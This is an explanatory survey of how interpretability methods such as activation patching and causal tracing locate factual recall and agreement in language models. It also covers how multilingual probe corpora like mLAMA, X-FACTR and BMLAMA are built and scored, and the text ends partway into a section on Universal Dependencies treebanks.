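# Multilingual probe corpora and whether factual and syntactic localisations transfer across languages

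## What it means for a localisation to transfer

Many language models handle dozens of languages with a single set of weights. Interpretability researchers try to find which parts of the network carry a given behaviour, such as recalling that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina or writing "are" instead of "is" after a plural subject. A localisation is a claim that a behaviour depends on particular parts, layers or positions in the sentence. Most localisations come from experiments on English. A localisation transfers if it also holds in another language, but "holds" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

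These experiments use a probe corpus, a set of sentences or queries that researchers build to elicit one behaviour so that they can observe the model's internals while it happens. For factual recall, they turn fact triples such as (Buenos Aires, capital of, Argentina) into cloze queries, which are sentences with a gap for the model to fill. mLAMA, for example, is a translation of an English set of such queries. For grammar, they use treebanks, which are collections of sentences that linguists have annotated with their structure. Universal Dependencies applies one annotation scheme to many languages. Researchers also write minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under study.

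### The parts of a model

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, draw this as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. At token $i$ and layer $l$ the vector is

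$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention adds and $m$ is what its MLP adds. Since each layer only adds to what was there before, the vector works as a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each token available to it, then copies a transformed mixture of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number in the intermediate vector is a neuron. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.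 A component is any part that can be measured or altered separately, such as a head, a neuron or a layer's whole MLP.

In GPT-type models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of a name is the first position where the model can combine information from the whole name.

### Patching one singular/plural pair

Take "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". One calls for "is", the other for "are", and nothing else differs. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, use this kind of pair in several languages. Activation patching is a way to find the components that carry the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general recipe, which for this pair comes to:

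1. Run the model on the plural prompt and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the singular prompt, where it should favour "is".
3. Run the singular prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved output from the plural run, and let the rest of the computation carry on.
4. Measure how far the prediction has moved from "is" towards "are", then repeat for the other heads.

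A common yardstick is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose this is +3 in the plural run, −3 in the singular run and 0 after the patch. The patch has then recovered half of the gap:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{singular}}{\text{plural} - \text{singular}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5$$

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compute this figure for each head over 50 prompts per contrast, so every language with overt agreement gets its own map of important heads.

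Such a map can be sparse in English. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes the agreement circuit of Pythia-1b, a small open model, as a few neurons at the subject, one attention head (head 7 of layer 13) that moves the number feature, and a few neurons in layer 14 that make particular verb forms more or less likely.

Patching only locates the parts of a model that deal with what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, whereas patching in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum locates the parts that deal with the language of the prompt, but not any recall machinery that both sentences use. The probe corpus therefore determines what is being localised, and a careless translation can change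 this without anyone noticing.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring either one brings it back, but breaking only one has no effect. If both heads are needed, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, but breaking either one removes it. Two studies that each used a different method on a different language could therefore get different maps even if the underlying mechanism were the same.

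### Tracing one capital city

Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "Buenos Aires is the capital of". The probabilities in this example are invented. In the clean run, the model predicts "Argentina" with a probability of 0.80, and the researcher saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "Buenos Aires", before the first layer, and the probability falls to 0.10. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but returns one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If the probability rises to 0.45, that activation has an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, out of a total effect of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where information about Buenos Aires matters for the answer.

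Corrupting a prompt with noise is convenient for multilingual work because nobody has to write a matched second sentence in each language, but the results may depend on how much noise is added. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) and report that their results are robust under different noise settings. Heimersheim and Nanda, however, point to later work in which slightly weaker noise left the model able to recover the right answer, and they recommend using a real second prompt instead. This is a greater concern when comparing languages, because the same amount of noise may disrupt a Korean name and an English name to different degrees.

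### What the English experiments found

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, an English model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues call this the early site, although its layers are in the middle of the network, to distinguish it from a late site at the end of the prompt, where attention matters more.

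They also tested the role of the MLPs by restoring clean states as before while freezing the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, which suggests that the output of those layers has to pass through the middle MLPs to be useful. From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

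Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked at how the fact gets from the subject to the answer. Their main tool was attention knockout, which blocks the final token from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a band of layers. They used about 1,200 correctly answered queries for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and arrived at a three-step account:

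- **Enrichment.** The early MLPs fill the last subject token with facts about the subject, most of which have nothing to do with the question. By the later layers of GPT-2, close to half of the 50 words that best match this vector are related to the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%; switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
- **Relation.** Information from the rest of the query ("is the capital of") reaches the final token. Blocking it lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
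- **Extraction.** In the middle and upper layers, attention heads pull the one relevant attribute out of the subject's vector. Blocking attention to the subject here cost up to 60%. In GPT-2, attention wrote the predicted answer to the final position in 68.2% of queries, and the MLPs did so in 31.3%.

Some of these figures depend on translating intermediate vectors into vocabulary words, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation, especially in early layers. The account also covers only queries that the model answered correctly.

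Where factual recall is localised can differ between models even in English. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-based models but finds that recall in Qwen-based models is concentrated more in attention. If GPT-2 in English and another model in Turkish show different patterns, the difference may therefore come from the models rather than the languages, so a fair test compares languages within one model.

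### Same place, same role, interchangeable

Suppose a researcher has localised agreement in English and in Italian within the same model. The claim that "the mechanism is shared" could mean any of the following.

A localisation transfers in the **same-place** sense when the same components matter in both languages. Gidi and colleagues test this by correlating the two languages' maps of patching scores. Other studies measure overlap, the share of selected components that two languages have in common, and compare it with the overlap expected by chance. Whether the components are the same is a well-defined question within a single model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that it is hardly well defined between models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

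A localisation can transfer in the sense that its components play the same role in both languages. Gidi and colleagues measure how much of a head's attention goes to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else when the model is about to produce the verb ending. This measure describes a head's role only coarsely. It also covers only heads that rank among the top 20 in both languages, so it cannot detect two different heads doing the same job.

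**Interchangeable:** an activation or a direction taken from one language works in the other. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copy the vector at the last token of an English query into a query in another language and see what comes out. Boguraev and colleagues transplant something narrower. They search the English activations for a single direction $a$ that controls the verb, so that replacing an activation $b$ with

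$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

where $s$ is the activation from the other member of the minimal pair, flips the prediction and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ untouched. Then they apply the English direction to minimal pairs in Italian.

A toy model shows how much these claims can differ. In the model, one attention head carries grammatical number from subject to verb in both languages and writes two values into the residual stream. In English it writes (+1, 0) for plural and (−1, 0) for singular. In Italian it writes (0, +1) for plural and (0, −1) for singular. Later layers use the first value to choose the English verb and the second to choose the Italian verb. The logit difference between the plural and singular verb is three times the value used. The table shows how overwriting the head's output affects an Italian singular sentence.

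| What goes into the Italian singular run | Head's output | Plural minus singular logit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no patch) | (0, −1) | −3 | 0 |
| The Italian plural output | (0, +1) | +3 | 1 |
| The English plural output | (+1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| The English singular output | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| The Italian plural output, along the English direction only | (0, −1) | −3 | 0 |

Patching within each language gives full recovery at the same head, so the claims of same place and same role both hold. But the English direction does nothing in Italian. The recovery of 0.5 in the third row shouldn't be read as partial transfer, because patching in the English *singular* output gives exactly the same score. Both patches remove the Italian singular signal, and neither supplies a plural one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that damages the model's preference for the wrong answer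 will improve the logit difference.

Something like the toy case seems to occur in real models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced how models work out who receives something in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The same components recurred across four languages, but the signals that passed between them were often specific to one language. This is what one would expect to see if transplanting a signal failed, but it does not prove that a transplant would fail, because tracing a signal is a different experiment from transplanting it.

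To choose which heads to monitor in Italian, it is enough to know that the localisation is in the same place as in English. But steering Italian text with a direction found in English requires interchangeability between the two languages, which a high overlap score does not establish.

### The case for a control task

Some components contribute to almost everything a model does. For example, a late MLP that raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely would appear in the localisations of English agreement, Italian agreement and capital cities. The overlap between English and Italian would be real, but it wouldn't show how the model handles agreement in either language.

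Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two English tasks, the John-and-Mary task above and one about coloured objects. They found that about 78% of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both, and they suggest that the model reuses a general procedure, which is plausible. But this means that a 78% overlap between the circuits for English and Italian agreement might be no more than two unrelated tasks would produce. Comparing with randomly chosen heads does not solve this, because general-purpose heads will raise the overlap above chance for any two tasks.

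Carefully chosen prompt pairs keep some general-purpose components out of a localisation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Components that only represent that the answer should be a country behave the same in both runs, so patching does not pick them out. It can still pick out other general components, such as a head that passes on whatever differs between the prompts. A shared answer format causes a similar problem. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that two of its tasks both end in yes or no, so its comparison cannot separate shared weighing of evidence from shared processing of the answer.

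Researchers therefore need a control task, a second behaviour on which they expect no transfer. Boguraev and colleagues use several. In one, they keep the sentence but swap the verbs for unrelated words, so that "The man/men beside the car" has to lead to "dog" or "run". In another, they take a direction found for one construction, such as number agreement, and try it on a different one, such as the gender of a pronoun. Transfer between languages counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds transfer to these controls. For overlap scores, the equivalent is to compare English agreement with both Italian agreement and an unrelated English task. If the two agreement maps share 16 of their top 20 heads, there is almost no extra overlap to explain when the unrelated task shares 15 with English agreement, but a good deal when it shares only 4.

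The right control depends on the claim. Pronoun gender is a demanding control for number agreement because a model might well use some of the same mechanisms for both. If the localisation also transfers to pronoun gender, the shared part is broader than number. Recalling capital cities is a lenient control. It would detect a late MLP that sharpens every answer, but not a head that handles every kind of agreement.

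## Multilingual fact sets and what their scores show

Most multilingual sets of cloze queries began as tests of how much a model knows. Interpretability researchers later adopted them because comparing factual recall in Italian and English requires facts that the model can recall in both. Researchers have also used the scores as evidence about where a model stores facts. If a model names the right country for an English query but the wrong one for a Finnish query, the fact may seem to be stored in a part of the network that only English uses.

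### From LAMA to mLAMA

*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) builds on LAMA, an English set that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. LAMA has 39,567 fact triples in 44 relations, most of them from Wikidata. Each relation has one hand-written template, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]".

To build mLAMA, Kassner and colleagues translated the templates with Google Translate, leaving the placeholders in. They checked that each placeholder appeared exactly once in the translation and repaired the templates where it did not. They took the names of people, places and organisations from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. A query is a translated template with a name inserted into the slot. Native speakers reviewed only the German, Hindi and Japanese templates.

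Many names have no entry in many languages, so Kassner and colleagues could translate an average of 34% of the triples across the languages they tried. They kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than 20%, and the average for those was 43%. Scores in two languages therefore usually come from different sets of facts.

These gaps matter because they are unlikely to be random. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, tested Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on part of mLAMA. The model picked the right answer for 71% of the Croatian queries and 51% of the Russian ones, although its training data contained about thirteen times as much Russian. But the test included fewer than 2,000 Croatian facts, compared with about 6,600 Russian ones. The entities with a Croatian name are probably the better-known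 ones, which would make the Croatian test easier. Semenov and Sennrich decline to compare scores between languages for this reason.

### Typed querying and rel-p1

The mLAMA experiments used mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Unlike a GPT-type model, it uses the words on both sides of a gap to predict what belongs there. LAMA's original scoring takes the most probable word in the whole vocabulary as the answer, which rules out every answer longer than one token. It also penalises a model for predicting the wrong kind of answer. For "[X] was born in ...", the English-only BERT tended to predict cities, while mBERT predicted years.

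Kassner and colleagues replaced this with typed querying. For each relation they collect all the objects that occur in its triples, for instance every city that is somebody's birthplace, and the model only has to rank those candidates. If a candidate has several tokens, the query gets the same number of gaps, and the candidate's score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\text{token } i \text{ of } e \text{ in gap } i)$$

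A French query about a person's birthplace might have the answer "Hambourg", which mBERT splits into "Ham" and "bourg", although it has "Hamburg" as one token. If the two pieces get probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30, and the single token "Paris" gets 0.04, then "Hambourg" scores (ln 0.02 + ln 0.30)/2 = (−3.91 − 1.20)/2 = −2.56 and ranks above "Paris", which scores ln 0.04 = −3.22. Adding the logarithms instead of averaging them would give "Hambourg" a score of −5.11 and rank it below "Paris". Averaging keeps long names from scoring lower merely because they are long, but it can also favour a name with one very predictable piece.

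For answers of more than one token, typed querying raised the average precision across languages to 0.17, from 0.03 with the original scoring. But it also makes the task easier, because a model that could never have produced the Finnish name of a country can still pick it from a list.

The basic score is p1, the share of queries where the top candidate is right, averaged over relations. Because each language has its own set of triples, Kassner and colleagues report a ratio, rel-p1:

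$$\text{rel-p1} = \frac{\text{p1 in the language}}{\text{p1 in English on the same triples}}$$

Suppose 1,000 triples of one relation exist in Finnish, and the model gets 120 right in Finnish and 300 of the same 1,000 right in English. The Finnish rel-p1 is 0.12/0.30 = 0.40. Suppose only 400 triples exist in Thai, mostly about famous places, and the model gets 100 right in Thai and 250 of the same 400 right in English. The Thai p1 is 0.25, about twice the Finnish p1, but the Thai rel-p1 is also 0.25/0.625 = 0.40. The ratio removes the advantage of the easier set. It does not show whether the 120 triples the model gets right in Finnish are among the 300 it gets right in English.

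### What mBERT answered

Across the 53 languages, mBERT's rel-p1 ranged from around 0.2 to almost 1, and it was below 0.6 in 32 of them. Answers also tended to favour countries associated with the language of the query. On the same triples, the most frequent answer to "X was created in ..." was "Deutschland" in German (217 times), "Italia" in Italian (167) and "Nederland" in Dutch (172), although in English it was "Japan" (170).

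Kassner and colleagues then took the majority answer across languages. This raised p1 on LAMA from 35.0% with English queries alone to 41.1%, above English-only BERT's 38.5%. On a harder subset, which excludes facts that a model could guess from a name (such as the birthplace of someone with an Italian-sounding name), p1 rose from 25.7% to 32.1%.

These numbers are dated because mBERT is a small, early model, but the conclusion that Kassner and colleagues drew from them is still an open hypothesis. They concluded that mBERT has no common representation of, say, Paris across languages, and does not store facts about entities independently of language.

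The scores don't establish this. A network could store a single copy of "Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina" and still fail a Finnish query, either because it does not connect the Finnish wording to that copy or because it retrieves the country but does not favour its Finnish name. In either case rel-p1 would be low even though the storage is shared. The pull towards "Italia" is just as ambiguous. If a shared mechanism adds 2 to the logit of Japan while the Italian wording adds 3 to the logit of Italy, the model answers "Italia" even though it retrieved the right country.

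Pooling also cannot show whether a model has a separate store of facts for each language or one shared store. It would help if separate stores held different facts, but it would also help if the model made different errors in each language when retrieving facts from a shared store, because a vote cancels errors that the languages do not share.

### When the query itself is broken

Part of the gap between languages may come from the queries. Inserting a name into a fixed template often produces a sentence that no speaker would write. mLAMA's Russian template for "was born" has a masculine verb, which is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. In both Czech templates about capital cities, Google Translate mistranslated "capital" as *kapitál*, which means capital in the financial sense.

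To measure this effect, Semenov and Sennrich filled in the English templates first, ran the whole sentences through Google Translate, and compared the results with mLAMA's own queries for the same facts. For the four Slavic languages, they made a third version with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had to keep Wikidata's translations of the names. Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer against 50 others, and the table gives the percentage of queries where the right answer came first.

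| Language | mLAMA template | Whole sentence, Google Translate | Whole sentence, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 | |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 | |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 | |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 | |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 | |

The Google column overstates the effect of fluency because Google Translate could add clarifications, such as a note that "The Pianist" is a film, which help a model find the answer. Most of the gain in Chinese came from keeping a name's Latin spelling, often in brackets after the Chinese one. GPT-4o-mini had much less freedom, and scores on its version rose 3 to 4 points in Russian and Czech, barely rose in Ukrainian, and fell 5 points in Croatian. Fluent wording alone therefore probably adds closer to 3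 points than 10 in the Slavic languages, and it doesn't help in all of them.

A single wrong word in a template can lower scores much more. When Semenov and Sennrich tested in Czech whether Llama-2 could name a country's capital, accuracy rose from 52% with the template's *kapitál* to 89% with the correct phrase. In the other direction, from capital to country, it rose only from 79% to 83%. Judging by the template scores alone, one would conclude that the model recalls these facts far better from capital to country than from country to capital.

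Kassner and colleagues had found that correcting templates made little difference. Correcting six German templates raised p1 from 18.1% to 19.4%. Fourteen corrections in Hindi raised it from 5.4% to 6.2%, and fourteen in Japanese left it at 0.4%. This test is weaker than it looks because it used the original scoring, under which Hindi and Japanese were so close to zero that there was little to improve. Corrected templates also still receive names in their dictionary form, so errors of case and gender remain.

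Two other results are stronger evidence that the wording of templates matters little. With typed querying on 14 languages, mBERT scored 24% on the machine-translated templates and 23% on human-written ones that allow for gender and case. In a separate set, mParaRel, human corrections raised accuracy by only one or two points in a couple of languages. Both results come from BERT-type models that choose from a list of candidates of the right type. Llama-2 also chose from such a list, so the list alone cannot explain why wording mattered more for that model. The type of model or the choice of languages may be the reason. Running the same sentences through both kinds of model would settle this, but nobody seems to have done so.

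Mistranslation is a more serious problem for localisation than for scores, because causal tracing on the *kapitál* queries would compare how the model recalls capital cities in English with how it processes an odd Czech sentence about money.

Word order also makes it difficult to query GPT-type models, because the query has to stop just before the answer. In Turkish, Hindi and Japanese the verb normally comes after the object, so a query that stops before the object does not contain the relation. Semenov and Sennrich avoided the problem by keeping only relations whose object comes last. They also considered showing the whole sentence and telling the model to fill a marked gap, but this would mix factual recall with skill at following instructions.

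### How the other fact sets differ

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) handled grammar more carefully in *X-FACTR*. They wrote prompts by hand in 23 languages and marked where words have to change for gender, number and case, and software then inflected those words. Native speakers judged 88% of the prompts natural and correct. The model has to produce the answer without a list of candidates, although any Wikidata alias counts as correct. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and fell below 5% in languages such as Marathi and Yoruba. These figures are not directly comparable with mBERT's 35% on English LAMA as estimates of what such models know, because the answer format accounts for much of the difference. In a sample of over 400 errors in English, Spanish and Greek, almost a quarter repeated all or part of the subject.

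mParaRel, from Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, has several wordings for each relation, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". They used five translation systems and accepted a template if two systems agreed on it or if it came from Microsoft's. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 of the 46 languages, rejected 16% of those and amended another 20%. Most users of such a set will never see these errors in the other 35 languages. Fierro and colleagues, who later used mParaRel to study how models recall facts, added their own filters. They dropped triples that did not exist in every language and queries that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by".

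Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the same principle to a whole dataset. Their BMLAMA keeps only the queries from X-FACTR and mLAMA that exist, with all their candidates, in every language. It is therefore smaller than mLAMA, which has 37,498 triples in English. The 17-language version has 6,792 queries and the 53-language version has 3,070.

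The largest recent set is PolyFact (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), which contains 58,807 facts in 12 languages. Gemma 3, an open Google model, wrote its multiple-choice questions from Wikidata triples. The same group uses KLAR, a set of about 2,600 facts for which the model being tested writes its own answers.

ECLeKTic instead tests whether knowledge transfers between languages. Its facts concern topics with a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages, so a right answer in another language suggests transfer. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, object that this limits the set to rare or culture-specific entities and excludes facts of general interest. They also count KLAR among the sets with machine-translated templates.

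| Set | Languages | Source of the facts | Wording | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLAMA | 53 | LAMA's English triples | Machine-translated templates | Ranks all objects of the relation |
| X-FACTR | 23 | Wikidata, weighted towards frequently mentioned facts | Hand-written prompts with inflection | Fills the gap freely |
| mParaRel | 46 | Wikidata triples from the English ParaRel | Machine-translated paraphrases, partly reviewed | Ranks all objects of the relation |
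| BMLAMA | 17 or 53 | Queries from X-FACTR and mLAMA that exist in all languages | As in those sets | Ranks about ten candidates |
| KLAR | 17 | 20 relations, such as capital and manufacturer | Machine-translated templates | Writes an answer after three examples |
| ECLeKTic | 12 | Topics with a Wikipedia article in one language only | Questions in ordinary prose | Writes an answer |
| PolyFact | 12 | Wikidata triples in 14 relations | Questions by a language model | Chooses from four options |

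Requiring every fact to exist in every language makes scores comparable but limits which facts can be included. An entity with a name in 53 languages is likely to be famous, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that BMLAMA's facts probably matter more to the Western world. DLAMA, which Keleg and Magdy published in 2023, instead balances the number and variety of facts across cultures. Semenov and Sennrich say that it is one of very few sets that do this, and that such balance is much harder to achieve for more than three or four languages. They also list it among the sets that rely on language models for translation.

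BMLAMA or PolyFact is the natural choice for testing whether a localisation transfers, because a researcher needs the same fact in both languages and a model that gets it right in both. The result then applies to well-known facts. ECLeKTic is poorly suited to this test because the model is expected to fail in most languages, but that makes it useful for testing whether a model can access knowledge from one language in another.

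Even carefully built fact sets contain errors. Von Rad and colleagues discarded about 41% of their candidate facts and still found defects in 3.85% of the translated test questions, which they repaired. In 784 Arabic questions about citizenship, "country" had become "municipality". Some English questions contained invented details, such as "the 1979 film Darr", although Darr is from 1993.

### Do the languages agree?

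In the Finnish example above, a rel-p1 of 0.40 does not show whether the model gets the same facts right in both languages. Jiang and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of facts right in both languages by the number right in at least one. If all 120 Finnish successes are among the 300 English ones, the overlap is 120/300 = 40%. If the two sets are unrelated, about 36 facts will be in both by chance, and the overlap is 36/384 = 9%.

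For mBERT on X-FACTR, the highest overlap was 34%, between English and Dutch. Half of the facts that it got right were right in only one language. Only 3% were right in more than five languages, and in most of those the answer was already part of the subject's name. One fact that it got right only in Chinese was that Tencent develops Tencent QQ, a messaging service. In English it answered "QQ", presumably because English text mentions the company far less often.

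This overlap ignores wrong answers. If a model believes in both Spanish and English that The Godfather is originally in Russian, the error suggests a shared source just as much as a correct answer would. Qi and colleagues therefore compare the whole ranking of the candidates. For a query with $N$ candidates, let $P@j$ be the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two languages have in common. The consistency of the query is a weighted average,

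$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

and RankC is the mean of this over all queries. The weights fall steeply, so the top of the ranking dominates. In an example that Qi and colleagues give, a model ranks the possible original languages of The Godfather as Italian, English, Russian for an English query and as Italian, Russian, English for a Spanish one. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top candidates agree ($P@1 = 1$), the top two share one of two ($P@2 = 0.5$), and the top three are the same ($P@3 = 1$), so the consistency is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The shared answer is wrong, as the film is in English, but that doesn't affect the score.

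With about ten candidates, the first weight in RankC is 0.63. Two languages that always have the same top answer therefore score at least 63%, which Qi and colleagues treat as the mark of high consistency. If both rankings are random, the expected $P@j$ is $j/N$, and RankC is about 16% for ten candidates.

Average RankC on BMLAMA-17 was 32% for two multilingual models, XLM-RoBERTa-large and mT5-large, and 25% for BLOOM-3b, an open GPT-type model. Each agreement on the top answer contributes at least 0.63, so BLOOM-3b's 25% means that, on average, two languages shared a top answer on at most 40% of queries. Between the smallest BLOOM model and one with five times as many parameters, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but RankC rose only from 23% to 25%.

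Across the 53 languages, consistency between two languages (RankC) had a correlation of about 0.7 with the share of tokens they have in common in BMLAMA, but only 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely related they are. Russian and Ukrainian were BLOOM-3b's most consistent pair, but when the Russian and Ukrainian versions of a query about where David Cameron worked shared few tokens, the model answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. Qi and colleagues conclude that knowledge may pass between languages mainly through shared word pieces and less through deeper representations. Some of the correlation could arise even if no knowledge passes between languages, because languages that write "Microsoft" identically give the model nearly identical candidates to rank. But when Qi and colleagues measured shared vocabulary on unrelated text, the correlation was still above 0.6.

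High agreement between languages needs as much caution as low agreement, because a model can be guessing in the same way in each. Fierro and Søgaard found this problem within a single language. mBERT's answers to Japanese paraphrases matched 52% of the time, about as often as in English, but partly because it kept predicting the same frequent token. Its answers both matched and were correct only 10% of the time in Japanese, compared with 28% in English.

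von Rad and colleagues found a similar trap in their own draft. A rule that ignored the question and picked whichever option was most often the right answer elsewhere in the set scored 70%, where blind guessing would give 25%. The rule works equally well in all twelve languages, so a model that had picked it up would look consistent without knowing anything. Once they redrew the wrong options, the rule scored 29%.

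The number of answer options also affects RankC. OLMo-2, an open model trained mostly on English, scores 57% on PolyFact and 37% on BMLAMA. Random rankings would score about 38% on PolyFact, which has four options. OLMo-2 is therefore 19 points above chance on PolyFact and 21 points above chance on BMLAMA.

### Missing, or out of reach

When a model answers a question wrongly in Finnish, it may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it from a Finnish query. One way to find out is to have the model work on the same question in another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) does this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In the most effective single-pass version, the model considers where the fact originates, chooses a language to work in, answers in that language and translates the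 answer back. The instructions stay in the language of the original question, and the model has no access to outside information.

Letting the model choose which language to think in raised accuracy over answering directly by 15 points on ECLeKTic and 16 on CLIKE, a set of Wikidata facts that Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested. Thinking in the question's own language gained only 6 and 7 points, so most of the benefit came from changing language rather than from the extra reasoning. Always thinking in English gained 9 and 12. Letting the model choose also did slightly better than having it think in the language where the fact originated (53.1% against 51.0% on ECLeKTic), so the language in which a model learned a fact is not necessarily the best one for recalling it.

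Many of the facts that a direct query misses are therefore stored in the network. The CLIKE result is particularly strong evidence of this, because Wikipedia covers those facts in the language of the question and the model still did better when it used another language.

Training can improve access too. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on PolyFact with a method that rewards right answers in twelve languages at once. They then tested it on KLAR after removing facts that also occur in PolyFact, so the training questions can hardly have taught it the facts tested. In ten languages not used in the training, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 19.2%. Much of the gain came from fewer incoherent replies, such as random numbers or mixtures of languages, so the earlier scores had partly measured the ability to produce an answer. In some failures, the model's internal activations already favoured "London"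 when it should have written the Spanish "Londres".

Access does not explain every gap. When Oji and colleagues removed all mentions of selected entities from the Persian training text of a small English–Persian model, the model could retrieve few of the facts in Persian that it could retrieve in English. Larger models may do better, but much of what looks like shared knowledge could have been learned separately in each language.

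Successful rerouting also does not show that the network has a single copy of each fact. Suppose English and Finnish have separate stores, and only the English one contains the capital of Argentina. The direct Finnish query fails, but its English translation succeeds. The same would happen if the two languages shared one store that Finnish wording seldom reached, so accuracy, overlap and RankC cannot distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to take facts that the model gets right in both languages, alter the part of the network that produces the English answer, and see whether the answer in the other language also changes.

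## Treebanks and minimal pairs for comparing grammar

Grammar has no fact triples, so a researcher comparing how a model handles subjects in English and Turkish needs a definition of "subject" that fits both languages, and sentences in each that contain one. Universal Dependencies (UD) provides both. Its annotation scheme has one list of word classes, grammatical features and relations for use across languages, and more than 600 contributors have used it to build treebanks.

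### One scheme for many languages

Every word in a UD treebank has a word class and a set of features. Each word also has a labelled link to one other word, its head, except the main word of the sentence, which has no head and is labelled "root". The table shows a simplified annotation of "The boys walk" and its Turkish counterpart.

| Word | Word class | Features | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET (determiner) | definite | *det*, attached to "boys" |
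| boys | NOUN | plural | *nsubj* (subject), attached to "walk" |
| walk | VERB | plural, third person, present | *root* |
| Oğlanlar | NOUN | plural, nominative | *nsubj*, attached to "yürüyorlar" |
| yürüyorlar | VERB | plural, third person, present | *root* |

Turkish has no definite article, so nothing corresponds to "The". Otherwise the two trees match, and a single search for plural noun subjects finds both sentences. A structural probe reads grammatical relations from a model's activations, and the shared labels let researchers train it in one language and test it in another.

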